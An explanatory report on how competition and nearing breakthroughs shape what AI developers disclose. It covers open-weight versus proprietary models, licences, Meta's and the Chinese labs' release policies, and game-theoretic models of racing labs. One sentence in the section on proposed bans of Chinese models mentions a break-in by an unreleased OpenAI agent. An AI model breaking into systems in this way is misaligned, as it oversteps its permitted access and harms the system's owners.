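# Open and proprietary AI: how competition and approaching breakthroughs change what AI developers share

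## What do AI developers share, and what do they withhold?

AI developers differ widely in how much of their work they make public. Some release a finished model for anyone to download. Others keep the model on their own computers and sell access to it. A few publish nearly everything, including the training text. Competitors can read whatever a company publishes, and some of it may help them build their next model, so the choice of what to share is commercial as well as scientific.

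A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which developers set through training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi on a family of six models, describes the stages of training in unusual detail. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. This stage used most of the computing power, and the largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training continues the same process on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text with longer documents. In post-training, the model attempts tasks such as searching the web or using software tools, a program scores the results, and the training software adjusts the weights to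 favour whatever succeeded. At every stage, developers choose the mix of data, the settings and the order of the steps, often after many small experiments, and these choices together make up the recipe.

### The layers of disclosure

The least a developer can disclose is that a result exists. A company can publish a mathematical proof but withhold the model that found it, as happened in 2026. Mathematicians can then check the proof, and rivals learn that a machine can find it, but nobody outside the company can try the model on other problems.

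A company shares more when it sells access to a model. Customers send requests over the internet to a model running on the company's machines, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. They can observe how the model behaves but cannot inspect its internals, and the company can change or withdraw it.

Most developers also publish evaluation results, meaning scores on tests of ability or safety. A score is more useful to outsiders when the developer explains the testing in detail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated thirteen companies' disclosure on a 100-point scale. It found that companies report many evaluations but often omit the details needed to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model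 can score well on questions it has already seen. When Amazon (2026) announced its Ergo model on 1 December, it gave scores on public benchmarks and on an internal benchmark that draws on tasks from its own businesses. Outsiders are better placed to check the public benchmark scores, some of which came from independently run leaderboards.

Publishing the weights is a bigger step, because the developer effectively cannot undo it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, adapt it with their own data and keep using it whatever the developer later decides. Yet the weights reveal very little about how the developer produced them. Those of the largest K2-Horizon model, for example, consist only of numbers, 758 gigabytes of them. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates models on many aspects of openness, calls weights "the most inscrutable component".

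That leaves the training data and the recipe. A rival can use a model with just the weights and some code to run them, but if it wants to build a better model, it would probably rather have the recipe, since it could apply the same methods to a larger model or to its own data.

Developers share different combinations of these layers, so calling a developer "open" doesn't make clear which ones it shares. When Wan and colleagues scored companies' transparency in 2025, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had all published the weights of their flagship models, but they averaged 30 out of 100. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which had withheld their flagship weights, averaged about 40. Among these seven companies, then, publishing weights was not a sign of greater transparency overall. Scores varied widely across the industry, from 14 for Midjourney, which sells an image generator as a service, to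 95 for IBM. The index covers much more than the recipe, including usage policies and economic impact, so it does not rank companies by how much they help their rivals.

The average score across all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that drop may be due to changes in measurement, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators, added new companies, and had to gather the information themselves for six companies. But some companies did disclose less on specific items. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

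*K2-Horizon* is close to the opposite extreme from Midjourney. The team released the final weights along with 380 checkpoints (copies of the models saved at different points in training), 21.6 terabytes of pre-training data, logs from 58 training runs and the code for each step. For the later stages of training, however, the team mostly released the programs that produce the data, so an outsider who wants the data has to run them.

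### Open weights, open source and proprietary

A model has *open weights* when its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. It is *open source* when the developer also publishes the code and the information about training data that others need to study and rebuild it. A model is *proprietary* when its developer keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use it only through the developer's service, if at all. Developers also have *internal* models, which they use themselves and have not released in any form.

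People often use the first two terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate definition for AI. It requires developers to supply the parameters, the complete source code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This information covers where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can download or buy any of the data that is available to them.

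The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lets developers withhold some training data, because the law often allows a company to train on material that it may not pass on, such as medical records or copyrighted text. A developer must share the data it legally can and describe the rest closely enough that, for example, a hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Critics object that without the full data nobody can properly reproduce a system or vouch for its security. OSI answers that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

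Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open OLMo models, uses the stricter definition of open source in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026). He requires the training data and code as well as the weights. He also treats openness as a spectrum and puts Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle, because Nvidia releases much of their training data but not all of it.

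The dispute makes little difference for the best-known releases, since they fall short of even OSI's more lenient standard. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the data information that OSI's definition requires. That finding doesn't extend to every open release. Mozilla's own introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model with its weights, data and training code, and K2-Horizon came out two months after that edition. When OSI's volunteers tried the definition on older models, the ones that passed came mostly from research groups such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), though Google's T5 also passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. Full openness is therefore feasible, at least for organisations that want it, but the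 companies behind the best-known models have mostly chosen to share less.

A developer can publish a model's weights and still use the licence to restrict what people do with them. Lambert notes that DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and Alibaba's Qwen models the Apache 2.0 licence, both of which allow free commercial use. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open carry custom terms that require a company selling access to the model to get a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million. Lambert does not count such terms as open-source licences. Much of this wording has never come before a court.

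Some critics accuse companies of "open washing," which Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, describes as claiming the good name of open source while meeting only some of its conditions. The missing information also has practical effects. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (Open Source Initiative, 2026) reports that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The undisclosed choices of a few developers therefore become the defaults for everyone who builds on their work.

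### The main developers in December 2026

The leading proprietary developers are Anthropic (the Claude models), OpenAI (the GPT models) and Google (Gemini). Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese: Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes users' requests to many models, Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026, seven of them from China. Outside China, the main open-weight developers are Meta, Nvidia, France's Mistral and, since 1 December, Amazon. The best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by some months. Several companies release both kinds of model. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025 and Google publishes those of its Gemma family, but neither releases the weights of its strongest models. Ai2, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the K2 team in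 Abu Dhabi publish data and code along with the weights.

### Common property, patents and trade secrets

AI has long been an academic subject, and academic researchers have their own norms about secrecy. A research norm is a shared expectation about what researchers must disclose, whom they must credit and how others may check their work. In the classic account, *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the American sociologist Robert Merton inferred the norms of science from scientists' habits, their writings and their indignation when a colleague broke the rules. He argued that scientists follow these norms because they believe them to be right, not just because they are efficient.

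Merton called one of his four norms "communism", by which he meant common ownership. Every discovery builds on earlier work, so the findings belong to the community, and the discoverer keeps no special right to use them or to stop others from doing so. The discoverer gets recognition, sometimes in the form of a name, as with Boyle's law. Merton argued that scientists quarrel so bitterly over priority, the credit for being first to make a discovery public, because recognition is the only property they have in their work. On his account, competition between scientists can also produce sharing, because recognition depends on publication and a scientist who wants to beat a rival has to publish. Merton contrasted this with Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. Later writers admired Cavendish's genius but disapproved of his not publishing.

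Publication also lets other experts check the work, and Merton thought fraud was rare in science more because of this scrutiny than because scientists were unusually honest. A developer that withholds its recipe gives up both this check and the credit. But Merton was describing what scientists expected of one another, and he did not measure how often they met those expectations.

Merton saw that his norm conflicts with treating technology as private property, and he quoted an American court's ruling that someone who makes an invention "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". The law offers inventors two main ways to keep a finding for themselves, the patent and the trade secret. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, explains both in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets. The two differ from each other nearly as much as they differ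 from Merton's norm.

| | Common ownership | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do others learn the finding? | Yes, through publication | Yes, the patent office publishes it | No |
| Who may use it? | Anyone | The holder, and others with permission | The holder, and anyone who comes by it honestly |
| How long does protection last? | There is none | In general up to 20 years | Until the secret gets out |
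| What if a rival finds it independently? | Credit goes to whoever made it public first | The rival still infringes the patent | The rival may use it, publish it or even patent it |
| What does the finder gain? | Recognition | A temporary monopoly | A head start |

To count as a trade secret, information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must take reasonable steps to protect it, such as signing confidentiality agreements with staff. A training recipe can meet these conditions. It may consist largely of published techniques, but WIPO notes that a combination of publicly known elements can qualify if the combination itself is secret. Knowledge of failures can also qualify, because a competitor could use it to avoid repeating them. For an AI company, that knowledge might come from months of unsuccessful training experiments.

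A trade secret gives no protection against honest discovery. A competitor may buy a product, take it apart and use whatever it learns. WIPO therefore recommends secrecy more for manufacturing processes than for products, which are easier to take apart. The same reasoning may explain why a company might release a model's weights, which are the product, but guard its recipe, which is the process that made them.

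A researcher who finds a better training method at an AI company has reasons both to publish it and to keep it secret. Publishing would earn the researcher recognition but give the method to every competitor immediately. If the company keeps it secret, the researcher gets no public credit, and the company keeps its advantage only until someone else works out the method.

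## Why would a competitor give away a model?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud provider can sell access to it without having paid to train it, and rivals can adapt it for their own products. In a July report on Meta, Fortune (2025) described this as the commercial argument against openness and the reason most leading AI labs keep their models private. A company that publishes anyway must expect to benefit in some other way.

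### What the developer gets in return

Openness can help a company hire, because some scientists will accept less money from an employer that lets them publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied job offers to biologists who were finishing their postdoctoral research, and found that employers who allowed publishing tended to offer lower pay. He compared the different offers that each scientist received, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which would have made comparing salaries across scientists misleading.

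*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that OpenAI said at its founding in 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish their code, and that one of its founders acknowledged in a private email soon afterwards that sharing helped with recruitment. But researchers mostly want credit for their methods, and releasing a model's weights gives them little of that. Recruiting is therefore a better reason to publish papers, which reveal part of how a model was made, than to release the model itself.

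A company may also give away a model because it sells something that people use with it. Lambert says such companies want to "commoditize their complements". Two products are complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. Suppose a business will pay up to $100 a month for an AI service, and the model's owner charges $60. The computing supplier can then charge at most $40. If a free model works equally well, the supplier can charge more, or the business can afford to run the model more often. Nvidia, which sells chips, publishes its Nemotron models, and Amazon, which sells cloud computing, now publishes Ergo. Meta sells advertising, and better AI features may keep people on its apps longer. As *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out, advertising revenue also lets Meta subsidise cheap models, while some of its rivals depend on API fees and subscriptions.

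This argument doesn't fully explain why such companies train models themselves. Nvidia and Amazon benefit from cheap models whoever makes them, and Chinese developers already give away good ones. To justify the expense of training their own, Nvidia and Amazon probably also need either customers who won't use a Chinese model or a model that runs especially well on their products.

A developer may also gain control over a standard. When many people build on the same model, they write tools for it and train adapted versions, and the original developer can reuse whatever works. People who have invested in those tools have a reason to keep using the model. Meta hoped for this with its Llama models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had long struggled against Apple's control over what Meta's apps could do on iPhones. Time reported that Zuckerberg argued an open ecosystem with Meta's models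 as the industry standard would benefit both Meta and the people who used them.

By 2024 people had downloaded Llama models nearly 350 million times, but those users were easy to lose. By August 2026 most of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese. Customers can easily switch models on a marketplace like that. Half of the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and proprietary models.

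For a little-known company, attention may be worth more than fees. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 when it published its R1 model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. That is surely an exaggeration, but DeepSeek clearly became well known before its models were in heavy commercial use. Some developers require publicity in their licences. Kimi K3's terms require products with more than 100 million users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. Lambert says such branding conditions have largely never stuck.

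Regulators have added another incentive to release models openly. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) links Meta's latest release to this exemption, although the model's size and custom licence make it doubtful that it qualifies. In the United States, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August on a government plan to test advanced models before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the plan asks only the developers of proprietary American models with the most advanced hacking abilities to submit them, and that submission is voluntary. Open-weight models could come under review later if their abilities increase sharply.

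### Prices and usage

Open-weight models cost 70 to 90% less to use than equally capable proprietary models, according to two studies cited by Björkegren. Mozilla's September 2026 figures show a smaller discount at the top of the market, where the best open-weight model scored three points below the proprietary leader on an index of ability, at 60% of the price. It scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5, at 30% of the price.

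Openness probably explains part of this price gap, since several hosts can offer the same open-weight model without having to recover the cost of training it. But a developer may also charge less because it is less well known or its model is slightly worse. List prices also leave out the work of running a model oneself. Developers in Mozilla's survey got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than proprietary ones, which Mozilla attributes more to poor tooling than to the models' abilities.

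Customers have adopted the cheaper models anyway. In August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests on OpenRouter, ending Google's 51-week lead. OpenRouter's figures may overstate the popularity of open-weight models, because many large companies bypass it and buy directly from proprietary developers. However, Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

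### Does the leader or the follower have more reason to open?

The leader can charge a high price because nobody else offers the same ability. If it published the weights, competing hosts would soon drive that price down. A follower can't charge as much, so it gives up less by publishing. The fall in prices may also hurt the leader more than it hurts the follower. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that good open-weight models will turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading developers' profit margins.

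On this reasoning, followers should publish their best models and leaders should not. A company's source of income should matter too, because a follower that earns its money from API fees has more to lose than one that earns it from advertising. Meta is a useful test case because its position in the race changed between 2024 and 2026 while its main business stayed the same.

### Meta's changes of policy

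Meta released the weights of its OPT research models in 2022. In February 2023 it offered the weights of the original Llama to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody leaked them to the public. Meta at first tried to get the copies taken down, but in July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download.

By the summer of 2024, Zuckerberg was making a full commercial case for openness. Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* (2024) includes his claim that developers could run the largest Llama 3.1 model for roughly half the cost of proprietary models such as GPT-4o. He also said that releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue, because its business didn't depend on selling access to models. Meta was behind at the time, but he expected Llama to become the most advanced model in the industry starting the next year. If that had happened, Meta would have had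 to decide whether to give away the leading model.

Llama 4 disappointed people in 2025. Meta later admitted to using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores, according to an April report by Fortune (2026). In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as quoted in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*. By then, Meta had begun assembling an expensive new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

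That group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without its weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that it was Meta's first model with closed weights, and that independent tests showed Meta catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Four months later Meta returned to open weights. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, and promised a version of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2. Mozilla's September edition mentions "a major US lab" that had returned to open weights in the previous six weeks, which, given the timing, is probably Meta. Meta released the larger model, which has 816 billion parameters, on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model received additional safety training and met the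 company's thresholds for release.

Meta kept its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary and published no performance figures for it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Zuckerberg had recently suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

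Zuckerberg defended the return to open weights in a 6,500-word essay. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), its main argument is that the greatest danger from AI is one government or company gaining too much power over it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" in the essay and no mentions of advertising. In August, Fortune (2026) put more weight on competition with DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose open models were getting close to the best American ones.

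In the essay, Zuckerberg also asked for policies that would help a company trying to catch up. He wanted the authorities to reconsider their opposition to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for government help against large-scale distillation (Ars Technica, 2026, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*).

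Meta's record fits the idea that a company shares less as it catches up. It published its best models when it was behind and withheld one when it drew close to the leaders. Advertising funded the models in both periods. But one company's history can't rule out other explanations. The safety concerns may have been genuine, and Meta may always have meant the closure to be temporary. Axios had already reported in April that Meta planned to release open models again.

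### The Chinese developers

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have gone further than Meta by publishing the weights of their flagship models. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has kept some of the strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, proprietary. One likely reason for sharing weights is that foreign companies may hesitate to send customers' data to a service in China, and open weights let them run the model elsewhere. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) says that many companies prefer Chinese models to more powerful but pricier American ones.

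Open weights also let other companies supply the computing power. Moonshot said in July that demand for Kimi K3 was pushing its processors to their limit. When an American host runs K3 on its own chips, Moonshot gains a user without needing more hardware. K3's licence also lets Moonshot seek a share of a host's earnings if they are high enough.

Chinese developers seem to be becoming less generous as their models grow more valuable. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the permissive MIT licence. For GLM-5.3, in August, it wrote its own licence, which requires companies above a $10 billion threshold to pass a security review. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised the price of output from its own service by between 2.3 and 4.6 times, the first such increase by an open-weight developer that Mozilla recorded. Foster expects "strategic market openness", meaning openness that serves a company's competitive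 aims, to last and perhaps expand. So far these companies have kept publishing weights, but some now attach more conditions.

### gpt-oss, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo

OpenAI was a leader when it released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in August 2025, but the release is still consistent with the theory because OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger proprietary model, two days later. It could offer open weights to developers who wanted them, and who might otherwise have used a Chinese model, without giving away its best product.

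More Western companies released open models in autumn 2026. Capelouto (2026), in *The West’s open-source AI race kicks into high gear*, counted several such releases in one week. Later in October, the French company Mistral published Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that Kitson describes as a challenge to Chinese dominance of open weights. Mistral has no advertising or cloud business on Amazon's scale to support it. Its most likely advantage is with European customers who want to run a model themselves and prefer not to depend on an American or Chinese supplier.

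Amazon can earn money from the computing used to run a model even when the model itself is free. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Amazon presented its open-weights model Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. Few customers would pay a premium for the weaker model, so Amazon probably gave up little by publishing it.

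| Model | Released | Developer's position | Main source of income | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Behind | Advertising | Open, with conditions |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | Leader, with a stronger model ready | Subscriptions and API fees | Open |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closing the gap | Advertising | Withheld |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Slightly behind | Subscriptions and API fees | Open, with conditions |
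| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Behind, with a stronger model withheld | Advertising | Open, with conditions |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Behind | AI services for businesses | Open |
| Ergo | December 2026 | Behind | Retail and cloud computing | Open |

None of these releases was the best model in the world. K3 came closest, since it ranked first on a public test of website coding, but proprietary models held the top four places on the general index that Mozilla used. When models earned little money, leaders did sometimes publish their best work, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-1 and eventually all of GPT-2. This suggests that being ahead discourages openness mainly when the lead is worth a lot.

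But companies that are behind don't always open their models. Meta was still behind when it withheld Muse Spark. The pattern is also hard to separate from nationality, because most of the followers that publish their best models are Chinese and all three leaders are American.

### What investors appear to expect

Björkegren looked for signs that financial markets react differently to open and proprietary releases. He studied 47 releases between late 2022 and August 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 proprietary, and tracked yields on long-term US government bonds from 15 trading days before each announcement to 15 days after. He used a regression to estimate the average change in yield on each day of that window, relative to the general trend and allowing for overlapping windows. Adding up these daily changes gives the total movement around a release.

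In a simpler comparison of medians, yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around proprietary releases and rose by about as much around open ones. The regression showed slightly larger changes in the same directions. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the net effect was close to zero.

Bond yields partly reflect what people expect of the economy. If investors think everyone will soon be much richer, saving becomes less urgent and long-term interest rates should rise. If yields rise more after open releases than after proprietary ones, investors may therefore expect more growth from the open releases. But open models might also raise yields by leading firms to borrow to buy their own computing equipment.

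The difference between the two groups is better established than the rise around open releases, which some tests could not distinguish from the general trend. Björkegren found no meaningful difference based on a model's performance or distance from the frontier. Among open releases, he also found none between Chinese and other developers. But the sample is small, and other economic news may have coincided with the releases. Share prices are more directly relevant to a developer's choice. There was weak evidence that shares of US technology firms closely associated with AI did worse around open releases, as would be expected if free models reduce profits, but the data were too noisy to support much confidence.

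### How governments could change the calculation

In July 2026, the release of Kimi K3 revived a debate in Washington over banning Chinese models. White House officials said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes the options officials had considered, including limiting government purchases, issuing cybersecurity warnings and adding companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively stop Americans from using those companies' technology without a licence.

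Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, points out that a ban would have been hard to enforce because anyone can download the weights. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that a ban would also have put American researchers at a disadvantage while developers elsewhere kept using the models. It would not have removed the security threat either, since attackers abroad could still get the models. The commentary adds that open models can help defenders. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to respond to a break-in by an unreleased OpenAI agent. According to The American Conservative, Zuckerberg also opposed a ban, even though Meta might have gained customers from one.

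Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", though more precisely, no ban had followed. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, but was restricting purchases by its own agencies. In November officials were considering a milder measure, a "name and shame" campaign that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Such a rule would not stop anyone from downloading the weights, but it could give American open-weight developers an advantage with customers who worry about their reputation.

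China's government may have more influence over what Chinese companies release. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models and agents. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

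These rules could make companies more or less likely to release their models openly. A developer that wants foreign customers to run a restricted model on their own machines would find it easier to get permission for an open-source release than for a private sale. But it could avoid the licence by keeping the weights in China and selling access over the internet. It would then lose customers who refuse to send their data there, and it would need enough chips to serve everyone else. The Chinese developers that publish their best models will probably keep doing so if the ministry approves open releases quickly. Slow or uncertain approval would give them more reason to publish older models and sell access to the newest ones, much as Meta and OpenAI already do.

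## Why does sharing cost more as a breakthrough gets closer?

A company with a finished model must decide whether to give it away or sell it. Researchers face a similar choice earlier, when they reach a finding that is only a step towards a larger goal. Publishing this intermediate result earns them credit but may help a rival reach the goal first.

*Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?*, by the philosopher Boyer (2013), gives the laser as an example. By the summer of 1958, the physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had worked out how a laser would function but had not built one. They published the idea, applied for a patent, and soon became famous. Applying early also protected them, because Gordon Gould filed a similar application the following March and lost because theirs came first. But their paper gave competitors crucial help and set off a race among American laboratories,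 which Theodore Maiman won by building the first working laser in May 1960. If Schawlow and Townes had kept quiet, they might have built it themselves, but Gould would have got the patent.

### A race between two labs

An example shows how the choice of whether to share changes as the goal gets closer. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real race. Two labs are competing for a prize worth V, which only the winner receives. Each is equally likely to be the next to complete a step. One lab has just finished a step in private and has *a* steps left, while its rival has *a* + 1. Neither will publish anything later.

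If the leading lab keeps its step secret, the race will be over after at most 2*a* more steps. Its outcome is then like that of 2*a* coin flips, with heads for each step by the leader, who wins with at least *a* heads. The leader is as likely to get more heads than tails as the reverse, and it also wins if the two are equal. Its chance of winning is therefore one half plus half the chance of a tie:

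1/2 + C(2a, a) / (2 × 4^a)

Here C(2a, a) is the number of ways to choose which *a* of the 2*a* flips come up heads. If the leader publishes, both labs have *a* steps left and each wins half the time. Publishing therefore lowers the leader's expected payoff by the second term of the formula multiplied by V.

| Steps left for the leader | Chance of winning with the step secret | Cost of publishing, as a share of V |
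|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 3% |
| 10 | 59% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 16% |
| 2 | 69% | 19% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |

In the last row, the rival can win only by taking two steps in a row, which happens a quarter of the time. A one-step lead matters little when a hundred steps remain, because the rival has plenty of time to catch up. Over long distances, the cost of sharing roughly doubles each time the remaining distance falls to a quarter of what it was.

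The lab should publish only if the credit for the step is worth more than this cost. Suppose the credit is worth 12% of V and the lab gets it only if it publishes immediately. The lab should then publish while six or more steps remain, and keep its results secret once five or fewer remain. With a larger prize, it should stop sharing earlier. If the prize doubles and the credit stays the same, the lab should stop publishing with 21 steps left.

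The example also helps explain why companies that are behind publish more. When a follower publishes a step the leader has already taken, the leader gains nothing, though anyone further behind does.

### When rivals return the favour

A lab may also share because it expects its rival to do the same. Suppose that in each round, sharing costs a lab *k* and the rival's result is worth *b* to it. After each round, the race continues with probability *d*. Each lab shares until the other holds something back, then stops for good.

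A lab that always shares gains *b* − *k* per round over an expected 1/(1 − *d*) rounds, for an expected total of (*b* − *k*)/(1 − *d*). A lab that takes its rival's result and withholds its own gains *b* once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when (*b* − *k*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ *k*/*b*. For example, if a lab gives up 3 by sharing its own result and gains 4 from its rival's, sharing is at least as good only when the race is at least 75% likely to continue.

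Near the end, *d* falls because the next step may finish the race, and *k* rises, as in the table. The rival's results also become more valuable, so *b* rises too, but not by enough to keep the labs sharing. When two labs compete for a fixed prize, any gain in one lab's chance of winning is an equal loss in the other's. So *b* can exceed *k* only by what sharing saves, for example by avoiding duplicate experiments. Suppose it saves 9% of V per round. With ten steps left, *k* is about 9% and *b* about 18%, so the labs will share if the race is at least about 50% likely to continue. With one step left, *k* is 25% and *b* is 34%, so the race must be at least 74% likely to continue, at a point when it is likely to end soon. If sharing saves nothing, *b* equals *k* and the labs never have a reason to share.

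Reciprocity also depends on nobody knowing exactly when the race will end. If both labs know which round is the last, neither has a reason to share during that round. Sharing in the round before then won't be returned, so neither has a reason to share there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Labs that expect to compete again for another prize have more reason to keep sharing, since their rivals will remember how they behaved.

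Publishing is a clumsy way to reward cooperation, because anyone can read a paper, including companies that publish nothing. Nautilus' *The Public Cost of Private Science* notes that industry researchers can freely read academic work, while academics typically cannot use industry's findings. A lab that withheld its papers to punish a company for not publishing would also be withholding them from everyone else.

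### Priority, profit and secrecy

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David attributed secrecy to the rewards researchers compete for. In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985), they described scientists as adding to a public stock of knowledge, and technologists as seeking the income that owning a discovery can bring. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) developed this distinction in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, defining a laboratory more by its attitude to disclosure than by its subject or funding. A publicly funded military laboratory that keeps its findings secret therefore belongs to technology. A company that discloses a finding loses its head start and may also help rivals challenge its patents. Kao (2022) found drug firms trying to avoid this risk, among others.

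Academic scientists keep some results secret too. Funders cannot easily observe how hard a scientist works, so they reward being first to make a discovery. Scientists therefore hurry to publish finished discoveries, but Barba Navaretti and colleagues observe that scientists are reluctant to disclose partial results in case a rival uses them to reach more important ones. Dasgupta and David had made a similar point in *Toward a new economics of science* (1994), contrasting the norm of full disclosure with "the individualistic competitive urge to win priority races". According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, they thought repeated dealings and strong norms limited many of the resulting problems.

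### When is it rational to publish an intermediate result?

Boyer tested this worry with a formal model. Two scientists work through a chain of steps, and in each period each has the same probability *p* of completing the next one. Whoever publishes a step first gets its reward, and the other scientist can then continue from there. If all the steps are equally hard and equally rewarded, even a selfish scientist does better by publishing each step immediately than by publishing everything at the end. A scientist who waits keeps a lead but risks losing the reward for a step if the rival publishes it first.

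Sharing stops being the better choice when the last step is worth much more than the first. For a project of two steps with rewards v1 and v2, Boyer proved that the scientist should withhold the first result exactly when v2 > v1 × (2 − *p*)/(1 − *p*). When research is hard, *p* is small and the threshold is close to 2, so secrecy is better if the final result is worth more than about twice the intermediate one. Secrecy is also better if the rewards are equal but the last step is more than about twice as easy, because whoever has the first result can expect to finish soon.

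This threshold fits the race between two labs if the leader can still earn the credit without publishing immediately. With one step left, publishing lowers the leader's expected winnings by 25% of the prize. If the leader waits, it loses the credit only when the rival completes the missing step before the leader finishes, which happens half the time. Publishing is therefore worthwhile only if half the credit is worth at least a quarter of the prize, which means the prize can be at most twice the credit.

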